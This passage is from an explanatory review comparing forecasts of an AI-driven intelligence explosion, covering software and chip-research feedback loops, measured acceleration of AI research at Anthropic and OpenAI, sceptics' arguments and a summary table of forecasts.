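Two past changes are also very few to generalize from. They do show that long periods of steady growth have ended before, so the 15-year figure need not be permanent.

### Why software would probably go first

Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work. The work is digital, much of it has clear measures of success, and the companies have detailed records of how they do it. They can also put a better model to work as a researcher almost immediately. Chip research is harder to automate. According to Forethought, experts at many companies often pass on their knowledge in person, which leaves little for a model to learn from, and an AI has to wait for physical experiments to find out whether it was right.

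Chan and colleagues calculate how fast the software loop might run after full automation. They start from estimates, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9, of the returns to research in three branches of AI. On average, these imply that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. The first would take four and a half months, about the recent pace. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

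A new chip design now takes 27 to 36 months to reach customers in quantity. If AI took over software and chip research on the same day, the software loop could therefore reach ten times its starting pace before the first chip that AI designed from scratch was widely available. Chip design would also speed up during that time, but manufacturing would still take many months after the design was finished.

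The 17-month forecast rests on some generous numbers. The average estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though larger groups usually duplicate some of their work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, and the returns stayed the same, the wait would be about 23 months. Two of the three estimates also have uncertainty ranges that extend well below one, where progress would slow down. At ten times today's pace, efficiency would double every two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies would need much shorter training runs, a lot of improvement between runs, or very large steps from one model to the next.

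In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two requirements for accelerating progress: AI has to become capable of a growing share of research tasks, and it has to do more research with the same amount of computing. Whether progress accelerates depends on the weaker of the two. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computers over more and more tasks.

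Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. The software loop ran away in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. The loop ran away in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

Tadepalli keeps the amount of hardware fixed, but in his equations the supply of AI research is the amount of computing multiplied by how much research each unit can do. This suggests that a chip twice as fast would help exactly as much as a program twice as efficient. The hardware loop would therefore help meet the requirement that the software loop is most likely to miss.

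So the software loop could make the hardware loop secondary, or it could depend on it. Forethought estimates that software efficiency could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, compared with six for chips. If most of that improvement came within a year or two, AI could become vastly better than human researchers while running on existing chips. Hardware progress would then mainly affect how far the process went afterwards, and much more capable researchers would be working on it. They could deal with slow factories better than researchers who were merely faster, because they might find ways to avoid some of the experiments.

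Hardware matters sooner if software progress stalls early. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion through software alone looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Software researchers would then spend much of their time waiting for more computing power, and their pace would depend on the chip industry's. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to tell whether experiments do have to grow this way.

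### Cheap hardware waiting for a program

*Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) asks what would happen if hardware was ready long before anyone knew how to program a human-level AI. If weak computers were the only obstacle, as people had usually worried, the first human-level AI would need one of the world's largest computers and would probably be slow and expensive. People would see it become cheaper and faster as computers improved.

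If software is the last requirement to be met, computers will have had years to get cheaper by the time somebody finds the right program. Its owners can then immediately run many copies, or fewer copies at high speed. The delay makes the arrival later but more abrupt, so slow software progress is not necessarily a reason to worry less.

Current figures suggest that hardware would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing to produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that could take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

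This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models. It might need to think for much longer or be a much larger model. OpenAI's customers also already use those tokens. But dividing the middle estimate by 100 would still leave 200,000 researchers, so a hardware shortage would probably not keep the first expert-level AIs few and slow.

Emulation could produce an even larger jump, because the brain data it needs might take decades to collect and hardware could improve a lot in that time. But the more hardware has already improved, the less the speed-up loop can add. If chips get close to their limits before the first emulation runs, it will start out cheap and fast on computers that can't get much better.

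### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues put the March figure at 1%. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share of work Claude led doesn't translate directly into a speedup. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would finish 1.33 times as fast. The figure covers research on AI, so it doesn't show whether Claude could develop a manufacturing process.

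METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. It spent eleven weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to internal data and about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

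The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes models from other companies. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly. The estimate is still the best direct evidence of feedback so far. METR ruled out computing growth as the cause, so the estimate supports the software loop but doesn't test the hardware loop.

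The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI ability had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. nostalgebraist attributes the speedup mostly to OpenAI, which had begun training models to reason through problems by trial and error. AI agents were then too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's own trend steepened by about as much in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. The two accounts differ over what has kept progress fast since then.

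Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if AI labour didn't cause the faster progress, research must have yielded more than expected for the same effort, which would also strengthen a feedback loop. He concludes that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, but raises his probability of an explosion afterwards only moderately. A twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of computing for experiments doesn't hold research back right away, but the shortage could still do so at five or ten times the old pace.

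Another measure is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the models' losses on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Using 13 of these models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

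A steeper fall doesn't show that AI caused it. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the change came with a model that combined two years of accumulated research. The company could then quickly apply computing power it had not been able to use well. If so, the steeper fall came from a backlog of human work, and the curve would probably flatten again. It would also be a small example of what Shulman and Sandberg described, where the hardware is available before the software that can make good use of it.

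Loss is an incomplete measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write programs. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Loss also doesn't show whether a gain came from better programs or more chips, or whether chips are improving faster.

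In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounded. She calls this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that each gain in AI ability will speed up research about as much as recent gains have, and one doubling of the pace is very little evidence for that.

### What faster thinking is worth in AI research

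Some estimates do address serial speed. Anthropic's staff had reported becoming about four times as productive with one of its models, and Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a lower guess, that progress would double if researchers worked through their tasks only about five times as fast. It reports that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a required speedup of about eight times.

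These are guesses, but they have very different consequences for digital researchers who think 1,000 times as fast as people. Under Amdahl's law, if thinking five times as fast doubles the rate of progress, then thinking takes up 62.5% of the time, and even infinitely fast researchers would make progress only 2.7 times as fast. If doubling the rate took thinking forty times as fast, the maximum would be just over twice as fast. But if every fivefold increase in thinking speed doubled the rate again, researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast would make progress about 20 times as fast. That would require them to keep finding ways to replace computing and experiments with thought.

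Chip research should gain less than AI research from the same increase in speed, because it also has to wait for wafers to be made. A modest gain in AI research would therefore be evidence against the speed-up loop. Even a large gain wouldn't show how much factories would slow the loop down.

### The sceptics' case

Hanson accepts that the whole economy might grow enormously fast, but he doubts that one small group would leave everyone else behind. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that useful systems improve through many small innovations by different groups. These groups buy most of what they need from one another and copy what works. A team with one clever program would still depend on the rest of the world, which would also be improving.

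Chipmaking fits this description very well. Forethought expects a chip technology explosion to involve at least Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, because no single country has the whole supply chain. But it thinks a software explosion could put one country, or even one company, far ahead. That company would already own its chips and could keep its methods secret. A short lead would also matter more. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a competitor four months behind is missing 40 months of progress at today's pace. So Hanson's argument is much more convincing for hardware than for software, and it would be weaker even for hardware if the software loop went far enough first.

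In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect advanced AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed the world, but most of their benefits came only after companies reorganized their work.

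An AI company can change how it works quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company had strong reasons to change, and its staff understood the tools better than almost anyone. A chip factory, by contrast, risks ruining months of production if it changes a process too hastily, and it relies on thousands of suppliers, some of which have no reason of their own to hurry. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore weakest for the software loop and strongest for new processes and fabs, where organizational change is part of the loop.

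AI might eventually run those organizations as well. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the customers and investors all ran on the chips, so nobody had to wait for a human committee. A country that wanted chips badly enough could also waive permit requirements and pay suppliers to expand. Both changes would shorten the years that companies now spend deciding, negotiating and building, though neither would make a thin film grow faster. How much time they would save depends on politics as much as technology, and the models mostly leave this out.

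### The forecasts compared

These forecasts have different starting points. Some start once AI has taken over research, and Cotra's starts in November 2026.

| Forecast | Main inputs | Result | Most sensitive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Past returns to research, delays and physical limits | 75% chance that software and chip technology together accelerate, or 90% with chip production | Past returns continue after full automation |
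| Davidson and colleagues | Links between research fields, and trends in AI progress | Singularity within six years, with software fully automated and other fields 5% automated | How fast automation spreads |
| Chan and colleagues | Returns to AI software research | Ten times today's pace about 1.5 years after full automation | Computing and training time don't hold research back |
| Tadepalli | Growth in AI's capability and efficiency, with fixed hardware | Software explosion in 49% of simulations | How fast efficiency improves |
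| Cotra | Recent acceleration at Anthropic | Superintelligence within a year, as a naive extrapolation | The acceleration compounds |
| Hanson | Two earlier jumps in economic growth | World output doubles every few weeks or months | The next jump is as large, and factories keep up |
| Shulman and Sandberg | Whether hardware or software is ready first | A more abrupt change if software comes last | Human-level AI is cheap to run when it arrives |
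| Kapoor and colleagues | Limits on human and organizational change | Society changes more slowly than AI does | AI can't remove those limits quickly |
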